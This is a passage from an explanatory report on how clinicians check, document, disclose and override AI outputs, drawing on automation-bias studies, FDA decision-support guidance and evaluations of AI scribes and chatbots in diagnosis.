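When a second program produces a rationale for an AI program's output after the event, the clinician gets a false impression of understanding the first program. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. However, in a talk covered by the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended explanations for auditing and monitoring AI systems, where they can help expose flaws and biases.

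Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection mostly concerns images, whose individual pixels mean nothing by themselves, unlike the entries in a patient's record. If an explanation shows that a risk score was based mainly on a high glucose reading, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense, and might realise that the nurse took the sample from an arm with a glucose drip. The doctor could then discount the score for this patient and report the fault.

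This reply succeeds for records, within limits. An explanation can expose a bad input, but it doesn't prove that the tool is reliable, and Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations can misrepresent the model. A clinician defending a decision should therefore rely mainly on the tool's test results in similar patients. They still need to know what information the tool used, to notice errors in it and avoid counting the same finding twice.

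### Reasons and citations from language models

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can give reasons in ordinary English, but those reasons are often wrong. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025), two clinicians reviewed language models' explanations of heart tracings and judged 23 of GPT-4o's 40 explanations and 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37 completely incorrect. Newer models have replaced both and presumably make fewer such mistakes.

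In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help radiologists make correct diagnoses. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4, a model from 2023: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis.

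Some of this gain may have come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. The reasoning's advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, though they note that this also removed cases in which its help mattered more. The reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnoses and explanations were correct.

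The study also recorded how often radiologists adopted GPT-4's diagnosis:

| GPT-4's answer | Bare diagnosis | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians to judge the advice. The table gives that conclusion only partial support. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted far fewer wrong diagnoses than those who saw the list, but no fewer than those who saw the bare diagnosis. They also accepted right diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was wrong, so they don't seem to have used the reasoning as a test of the answer. (GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the columns are not strictly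 comparable.)

A citation ought to be easier to check than a chain of reasoning, because the clinician can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a dermatology assistant that shows the passages behind its answers. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, saw the assistant's answer and passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although part of the gain may have come from considering the question a second time.

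Physicians followed the assistant more often when they thought a cited passage supported its answer, whether or not that answer was right. When the assistant was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to the right answer 77% of the time if they thought a passage supported it, and 34% of the time if they did not. When the assistant was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought no passage supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These last numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations, so perhaps the more tempting wrong answers also had the more convincing passages. Still, the physicians abandoned 15 right answers for wrong ones that no passage could really have supported. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians mistook passages on the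 right topic for evidence.

Citations are still useful. The assistant was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians found a supporting passage, and on 66% of the others. In a German trial that *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care* (2026) summarises, a urology chatbot that cited its sources scored 84% for verifiability, against 35% for ChatGPT. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which clinicians trusted recommendations more when they linked each claim to a guideline, though more trust is an improvement only if the claims are right.

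*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for this user and purpose. Primary care physicians interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (2026) said they checked answers by gut feeling, rereading, asking the model more questions and looking at how reputable its sources were. But a reputable source may not support the specific claim, so a clinician has to open it and find the sentence that does. The clinician can then cite the source itself, such as a guideline, in the justification, which is much easier to defend than citing the chatbot.

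### Independent review under US law

In the US, whether a professional can check the basis of a recommendation also affects whether the software legally counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The developer must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient.

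In non-binding final guidance dated 29 January 2026, the FDA explained how it interprets these criteria. For the fourth criterion, it recommends that developers identify the information the software uses and describe in plain language how they built and tested the software. The description should let professionals judge whether the data came from patients like theirs. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. A clinician with this information could complete much of the first, second and fourth steps of a justification.

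Developers do not have to make every step of the model traceable. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), the FDA has relaxed its expectations since its 2022 guidance and now accepts a summary that lets the intended user understand the basis of the recommendation.

The FDA's examples show where it draws the line:

| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Lists guideline treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient matches them | Not a device |
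| Predicts future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings for the radiologist to revise | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Analyses the image to produce the findings | Device |

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which it says increases under time pressure. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not defined "time critical", so developers have to guess where the limit is.

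Exempt software does not need FDA clearance, so the professional's own review may be one of the few checks on its accuracy. Yet the criterion concerns what the developer intends, so a tool can qualify even if a doctor with ten-minute appointments never opens its excellent documentation. The X-ray tool, by contrast, is a device no matter how well its results are explained, but even with FDA clearance, the radiologist would still have to judge what a flag means for this patient.

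The rules for language models are less settled. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper had received hundreds of comments by November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The American Medical Association has adopted a policy of working with regulators and developers on standards for evidence attribution, validation and explainability in decision support, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*.

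### What to write in the record

A patient may not discover harm from an AI-informed decision for years, and by then the clinician may have forgotten the case and the developer may have replaced the software several times. NHS Resolution therefore advises organisations to keep clear audit trails of how staff considered AI outputs and any reasons for following or overriding them.

Much of this is the hospital's job. NHS Resolution wants organisations to be able to establish which tools they were using at a particular time, which version of each, and what literature the tools pointed to. Without the version number, nobody can reconstruct what the radiologist saw. NHS Resolution also advises organisations to keep records of their contracts, the permitted uses of AI, staff training and how they monitor for drift.

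The clinician's part is to record the output, their own findings and the reason for the decision. A radiologist who follows a flag might write:

> The AI tool flagged the left upper zone. I see a 9 mm opacity there that was not on the 2023 film. The patient is an ex-smoker who has had a cough for ten weeks. I recommend a CT.

One who overrides it might write:

> The AI tool flagged the right lower zone. I think this is a nipple shadow because it has a match on the left and is unchanged since 2023. This finding needs no further imaging. Refer again if the cough persists.

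Each note contains a reason that does not depend on the tool. "AI result noted and considered" contains no such reason, and pasting it into every report does not show that anyone considered the result. The radiologist who missed the tumour would be in a stronger position with a note, made at the time, that they had checked behind both collarbones before opening the AI result. The reading would still be wrong, but the inquiry could see how the radiologist reached it.

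Ideally, the software would automatically log each output with its version and time. Clinicians would then write a reason only when an output changed what they did, or for significant rejections, which the New Zealand council already asks doctors to explain. With a chatbot, the clinician should also save the passage they relied on and its date, because the same question may later produce a different answer.

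### What to tell the patient

NHS Resolution tells organisations to notify patients about AI "where required", but does not list the situations that require it. Where consent is the lawful basis for using AI, organisations should record that consent on file. If staff refer a patient to an app that helps them decide about a treatment, the notes should mention the app.

This leaves clinicians with their regulators' rules, which range from the GMC's general duty to discuss uncertainties to the FSMB's advice to get consent before using any AI tool. A workable minimum is to tell patients whenever the AI could affect a choice they have to make. The patient with the flagged film should know that software raised the suspicion if that is a main reason for offering a biopsy. They should also know if the radiologist disagrees with the software, because they may want a second opinion. Clinicians should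 mention an ambient scribe before the consultation starts, while the patient can still refuse.

The explanation should cover what the tool found, what the clinician thinks and how sure they are. Most patients would wrongly take "The AI is 90% accurate" to mean a 90% chance of cancer. A GP could instead say that, of 100 people with the same risk and the same result, about 32 have a tumour and 68 do not. The GP can then explain what a CT scan would add and ask what the patient wants to do. Consent to the use of AI does not cover a biopsy, which needs to be discussed and recorded in the notes separately.

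## Catching a wrong output

A clinician who doesn't notice that an output is wrong will not override it, and may give a sincere but mistaken justification for following it. Even competent clinicians are prone to automation bias.

Relying too much on AI software leads to two kinds of error. A radiologist who recommends a CT scan for a harmless nipple shadow because the software marked it as a nodule has followed bad advice, which is an error of commission. Overlooking a tumour because the software did not mark it is an error of omission. The missed tumour behind the collarbone may have been one, though many radiologists would have missed it without any software.

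### Following bad advice

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what looked like a new AI product. Each image came with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were correct, so the radiologists had reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

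| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. But the figures probably exaggerate what happens in a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying them directly to practice because the researchers had simulated the product. The simulated product was also wrong on 30% of the later images, and no hospital should keep a product with that error rate. Because every image came with a suggestion, the table can't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have misread alone.

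A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both ways. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Experience seems to help, but three readers per group are too few to show that it protects completely.

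The problem also occurs outside radiology. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), tested hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 457 clinicians read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some AI predictions came from a standard model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' own baseline, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points.

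Other professions have less evidence of their own. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has tested sonographers with deliberately wrong AI suggestions while they scan a patient. A hospital that introduces AI for sonographers has to extrapolate from studies of mammography, chest X-rays and pathology.

Clinicians also sometimes treat patients on the basis of a wrong output. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or thin the blood.

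Clinicians don't always defer to AI. At a Stockholm hospital that used AI as a third reader for about 55,000 women, radiologists recalled only 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by a single radiologist alone, according to DOTmed. These recall rates don't show whether rejecting the AI's flags helped patients. But since clinicians already reject many of them, simply making clinicians more suspicious of AI could harm some patients.

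### Missing what the tool missed

The clearest evidence on errors of omission comes from the NHS. For *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited 10 breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool had missed.

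On those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, or from 10 cancers found to between five and six. Anything readers remembered from the first round should have helped them in the second, which makes the fall harder to dismiss.

The readers' eyes also settled on about 6% fewer points per second (0.44 instead of 0.47), while the number of cancers they found nearly halved. So a less thorough search is probably only part of the explanation. Some readers may have looked directly at the cancer but dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

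Another possibility is that readers were more reluctant to recall women in general in the second round. Specificity among healthy women whom the tool had wrongly flagged rose from 21% to 39%, meaning that readers correctly recalled fewer of them, and a general reluctance would produce both results. But a patient with an unmarked cancer is no better off if readers recall fewer women whenever the software is running.

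The same narrowing of attention can help. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports on a 2025 eye-tracking study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, in which radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, spending more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This is useful when the tool has flagged the right area, but a radiologist who looks less at the rest of the breast risks missing a cancer there.

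Developers could set their tools to flag more, so that fewer cancers go unmarked. The Nottingham team that ran the NHS study favours this because the study's readers were good at dismissing false prompts, but it also wants to avoid more prompts per case. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for those with four or more. A developer probably could not do both without building a more accurate tool.

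### Why competent clinicians accept wrong outputs

Clinicians miss wrong AI outputs partly because of anchoring, the tendency to stay near a suggested answer, whoever suggested it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate under either label. The problem therefore does not depend on special trust in AI, and a wrong note from a respected colleague might do the same damage.

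Checking also takes far more effort for a sepsis score than for an X-ray. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to corroborate. This is a problem for the rule that clinicians should check outputs as far as is practicable, because they are most likely to give up checking the outputs that nobody else can easily check either.

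Errors are also hard to catch because they are rare. In the low-risk group from the earlier table, one "clear" film in 892 has a hidden tumour. A radiologist who checks 50 clear films a day would see one about every 18 working days. On the other days, careful checking and no checking lead to the same report. The radiologist may also hear about a miss only months later, if at all, so checking keeps seeming like a waste of time. About 0.4% of North American women at screening have the disease, and Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss a larger share of abnormalities as the abnormalities become rarer. A very good tool could therefore make its few errors harder to catch.

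Fluent text may also make errors harder to catch, though there is less evidence for this. A chatbot writes as confidently when it is wrong as when it is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as a reasonable worry but found no studies that had tested it directly. The nearest evidence is a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

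Time pressure makes it harder to check each AI output, and clinicians usually don't decide how much time they get. More time alone doesn't solve the problem, however. Doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each written case and still had trouble catching wrong outputs.

### Doctors given faulty chatbot advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

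| | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The doctors did not have to use ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in each group consulted it. The scores appear to cover all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably around twice as large as the table shows.

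The trial is good evidence that faulty advice is worse than good advice, even for doctors with training, but weaker evidence that it is worse than no advice, because no group worked without ChatGPT. Some of the difference between the groups must come from the second group not getting good advice on the three altered cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations lowered accuracy below the level without AI.

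Doctors and software often make the same mistake independently, so it is easy to overestimate how much a wrong output influences a doctor. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to measure this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients with deliberately difficult conditions. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them.

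When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who could not see it did so 38.8% of the time. So around two-thirds of the apparent obedience might have happened anyway, and the remaining 17 points could be chance in a study this small. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's three diagnoses was correct, from 62.3% to 74.6%. (The research team includes someone from the company that makes it, and the doctors working without it could not look anything up.)

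An AI assistant can easily help physicians on average and still do harm in particular cases. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the assistant's answers, but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Only one of the 46 physicians did worse overall. A hospital could reasonably buy that assistant, but its physicians would still have to answer to the patients in those 23 cases for abandoning a correct diagnosis.

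### Signing a note that AI drafted

A clinician who signs an ambient scribe's draft adopts every sentence in it as their own, but may miss its errors even though they were at the consultation.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They assessed 356 of the drafts for errors and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

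| Problem in the draft | Share of drafts | Share of drafts where it was serious |
|---|---|---|
| Something important left out | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Something invented | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Something real but wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Content that could lead to unfair treatment | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Omissions were the most common problem, but invented details were more likely to be serious. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. One serious omission was a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, which the next doctor would want to know about.

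Altogether, 5.3% of the drafts contained a serious error. At that rate, a GP who sees 25 patients a day would get more than one such draft daily. The physicians were volunteers judging notes of their own consultations, and the scribe was a 2024 version, so the rate for a current product could well be lower.

Published error rates differ widely. *Beyond human ears* mentions studies that put hallucinations at around 1–3%, and explains that some researchers count only false facts while others include omissions and clinical inconsistencies. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three scribes in use, lists 618 findings in 17 categories and separately estimates how many distinct errors they represent. A hospital comparing two products needs to know that their errors were counted in the same way.

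#### How much clinicians edit

The Davis physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of drafts unchanged. They found no problem in 68% of the drafts they assessed, so they may have left a draft unchanged because it was good rather than because they were careless.

The differences between physicians are more worrying. One changed 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%. Taste and specialty account for some of this, since ear, nose and throat notes needed far more editing than family-practice notes. But a department could usefully ask the physicians who edit least how they review a draft. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the number of unedited notes over time to detect early whether physicians are becoming less vigilant.

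#### What a review can reveal

Reading an AI draft is a good way to find invented details. A doctor who did not listen to the patient's chest will probably notice a sentence describing clear lungs, at least on the same day. Omissions are harder to catch because the doctor has to remember the missing information without any reminder in the text.

Some omissions look like complete entries. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that also uses video, and the scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong. In one case, it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies. A reviewer who checked only that the allergy field was filled in would have missed this error.

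Clinicians can't catch some other errors, however carefully they review the draft. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers simulated consultations through an interpreter who made 20 mistakes. Two scribes carried 11 and 12 of them into the note. Of the 10 mistakes the interpreter made in translating the patient's words, the scribes repeated 8 and 10. The draft would match what the doctor had heard, so the doctor would sign it. A doctor writing the note by hand would probably have made the same mistakes, so this isn't a reason to prefer handwritten notes, but it does mean that a doctor's signature can't guarantee that the note records what the patient said.

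It is unclear whether AI scribes draft better notes than clinicians write themselves. Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, according to RT Magazine. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the scribes' notes were consistently lower in quality, especially in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. Yet *For the record*, a review published the same year, found studies in which AI notes scored well for organisation and thoroughness, and reviewers often preferred them. The products, visits and scoring methods all differed. Comparisons of raw drafts also do not measure the quality of the note after the clinician has edited it, which is what matters for the patient.

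Careful editing uses up some of the time that the scribe saves. Rebecca Andrews, a physician interviewed for TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, thinks review uses up all of it. If she is right, employers have no saved time to fill with extra appointments.

### Which remedies work

The evidence for remedies comes from written cases, stored images and laboratory tasks, and none of it shows that a remedy reduces wrong decisions in routine care. Some remedies still have better support than others, and a few are easy enough to adopt without waiting for stronger evidence.

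#### Judging before seeing the output

The usual advice is to form a view before opening the AI result. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance in general decision-making.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the wrong rating appeared first, radiologists followed it in 36.1% of cases. When it appeared after they had made their own reading, they changed a correct rating to match it in 33.9% of cases, so reading first barely helped.

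Those percentages are not quite comparable, because some radiologists who saw the AI's rating first would have chosen the same wrong category without it. The researchers also altered ratings rather than making the AI miss cancers. Reading the image first might help more when the AI misses a cancer, because the radiologist would search the whole image before the AI's output could reassure them. The NHS readers found many more of the 14 cancers without AI, which offers some support for this idea, but their study did not test reading the image before seeing the AI's output.

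With chatbots, having a structured process seems to matter more than whether the AI or the clinician gives an opinion first. Everett, Koshy, Olson and colleagues randomised 70 clinicians in a trial in which the AI gave its opinion either before or after theirs. The system then compared the two opinions and pointed out disagreements. Both versions produced better diagnoses than conventional resources, according to *AI Consilium*. This was an average improvement, though, and a clinician can become more accurate overall while still following the AI's worst advice.

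Reading a case before seeing the AI's output is worthwhile because a note of that first reading helps a later inquiry, whether or not reading first prevented any errors.

#### Explanations and heatmaps

In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations that should have helped clinicians spot the AI's bad reasoning did not make up for its biased predictions. In Milan, however, heatmaps showing which part of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved how often clinicians followed its wrong ratings, from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI's rating came first and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second.

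There are two reasons to be cautious about the Milan result. First, all six radiologists used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, after two rounds of practice on the same images. Second, the researchers created errors by altering the AI's rating, but the heatmap presumably still came from its original analysis, so a radiologist could see a heatmap that did not fit the rating. When an AI is really wrong, its heatmap and rating are likely to be wrong together.

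According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make it easier to verify the answer than to solve the problem from scratch. This condition may explain some of the disagreement between studies. A quotation from a guideline can make verification easier, but a heatmap usually can't. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane tells trainees that a heatmap should prompt another look rather than reassure them. Few developers have checked whether readers use heatmaps that way. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, found that tests with readers were uncommon.

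#### Showing uncertainty and forcing a second look

The best-supported remedy for chatbot errors is a warning specific to each case. Qazi's group tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 AI-trained physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, then a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. The researchers derived these by averaging ratings from three other kinds of language model. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

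The gain is real and a hospital could build a similar system, but the trial can't show whether the improvement came from the benchmark figure or the traffic light. Other models can also probably recognise errors planted by researchers more easily than those a chatbot makes naturally. If all the models learned the same outdated guideline, the light would be green for a wrong answer, which may well make that answer more persuasive than if there were no light.

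A hospital could instead require a second look whenever the clinician's finding differs from the AI's. This costs little if the findings rarely differ. It would not have helped the patient with the cough, because the radiologist and the tool both rated the film clear. To catch that kind of error, the hospital would have to pay for another reader, who cannot see the first report, to check a sample of the films that both rated clear.

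#### Training

In a trial in Pakistan, doctors accepted faulty AI advice despite twenty hours of training. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. Its results do not support hospitals relying on a training course alone.

Training on a particular tool's errors seems more promising than general AI literacy, if only because a radiologist who knows that the software performs poorly behind the collarbone knows to look carefully there. Pesapane suggests that trainees write one line each time they overrule the AI or change their mind because of it. After a year, the department would have a record of where the tool fails on the department's own patients. He also wants trainees to notice when they start reading faster. This is sensible but hard to follow, since he thinks people can't see their own automation bias.

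#### Holding people accountable for the right thing

Accountability can help people catch an automated system's errors, depending on what they have to account for. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong directions or failed to report a problem. Students who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, followed fewer wrong directions and missed fewer unreported problems. Making students accountable for other parts of the task, such as how quickly they responded, did not have the same benefit.

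The participants were students at a computer, and nobody has shown that the effect carries over to a radiology department. Dratsch nonetheless told the Radiological Society of North America that he thinks clinicians who feel accountable for their decisions will be less prone to automation bias. The experiment also suggests why telling clinicians "you remain responsible" may achieve little on its own. A radiologist is accountable mainly for speed if their manager asks every week how many films they reported but never asks about the films that the software wrongly cleared.

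## When rejecting an output helps the patient

An override, a clinician's decision not to follow an AI output, helps the patient only when the clinician is right and the tool is wrong. A radiologist who grows more suspicious of the software will catch more of its errors but also reject more correct outputs. Overriding a correct output can do as much harm when the clinician has thought carefully as when they haven't.

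### The odds in a disagreement

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a tumour. Suppose the tool answers correctly 92% of the time and the clinician 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so an X-ray that misleads one of them is no more likely than any other to mislead the other. Out of 1,000 X-rays, the results would be:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
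| Tool right | 736 | 184 |
| Tool wrong | 64 | 16 |

They disagree about 248 X-rays. With only two possible answers, one of them has to be right each time, and it is the tool in 184 cases, or about 74%. The odds are 184 to 64 in the tool's favour, or about 2.9 to 1. Dividing the tool's odds of being right by the clinician's gives the same figure:

(0.92 ÷ 0.08) ÷ (0.80 ÷ 0.20) = 11.5 ÷ 4 ≈ 2.9

If a wrong yes and a wrong no do equal harm, the clinician should override the tool only when further evidence favours their own answer by more than about 2.9 to 1. Looking again and feeling just as sure adds no evidence, because the 80% already includes that impression. Information the tool did not have can add enough. Suppose the tool flags a shadow that the clinician thinks is harmless, and an X-ray from 2023 shows the same shadow. If 60% of harmless shadows would look unchanged since then but only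 5% of tumours would, the old X-ray favours the clinician's answer by 12 to 1. The odds that the clinician is right are then about 4 to 1.

A clinician and a tool do better together than the tool alone only if more than half of the clinician's overrides are right. A clinician who always follows the tool gets 920 of the 1,000 X-rays right. One who overrides it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, gets 860. That clinician may well feel that the partnership works, because they would get only 800 right unaided, but the tool alone would get 60 more right. A clinician who overrides the tool only 60 times, and is right 40 of those times, gets 940.

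### What changes the odds

The 74% is an average, and rejecting a flag is very different from rejecting a "clear" result. Suppose the tool is right for 92% of people with a tumour and 92% of people without one, and the clinician is right for 80% of each. The patient's odds of having a tumour then rise from their starting value by a factor of 2.9 when only the tool suspects one, and fall by the same factor when only the clinician does.

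| Chance of a tumour beforehand | Tool flags, clinician sees nothing | Tool says clear, clinician suspects a tumour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 13% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 42% | 8% |
| 50% | 74% | 26% |

When 5% of patients have a tumour, a clinician who sees nothing on an X-ray flagged by the tool is right 87% of the time, even though the tool is more accurate than the clinician. Because most patients have no tumour, most of the flags that the clinician doubts are false.

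Even when a clinician is probably right to reject an output, that alone doesn't justify doing nothing. The patient who considered finding a tumour 19 times as important as avoiding an unnecessary CT scan would want the scan at any risk above 5%. At a starting risk of 5%, this patient should therefore have a scan if only the tool flags the X-ray, but not if only the clinician finds it suspicious, unless the clinician has further evidence. At a starting risk of 20%, the patient should have a scan in either case. The same reasoning applies to Lewis, the radiographer in the workshop scenario who saw nothing where the tool flagged a tumour. A 13% risk could justify another scan, but hardly a course of drugs with serious side effects.

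Overriding the tool is less likely to help when the clinician and the tool tend to make the same errors. If both were wrong about 50 of the 1,000 X-rays instead of 16, only the clinician would be right about 30 and only the tool about 150. When they disagreed, the odds against the clinician being right would rise to 5 to 1.

In practice, clinicians and AI tools make partly different errors. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, had two radiologists and an AI tool separately read the mammograms of 15,356 German women. Of the 115 cancers found, the tool alone found 10 and the radiologists alone found 13. Nobody could count the cancers that all of them missed. The nine invasive cancers that only the tool found were of a type that usually grows slowly, whereas four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. A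 simple count of errors would not reflect this difference. The clinic recalled women flagged by either the tool or the radiologists if a joint meeting agreed, which meant 149 more recalls for the 10 extra cancers.

The odds can also change with a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography tool. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, which halved the share it scored lower. A radiologist who had learned how often to distrust the old version's lower scores would distrust the new version's too often. The newer version improved mainly on cancers that radiologists already found. Among cancers that came to light between screenings, some of which radiologists had presumably missed, it still gave the highest score to about 45%.

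### Doctor and AI against either alone

Two studies cast considerable doubt on the long-held expectation in medical informatics that a person working with a computer would outperform either alone.

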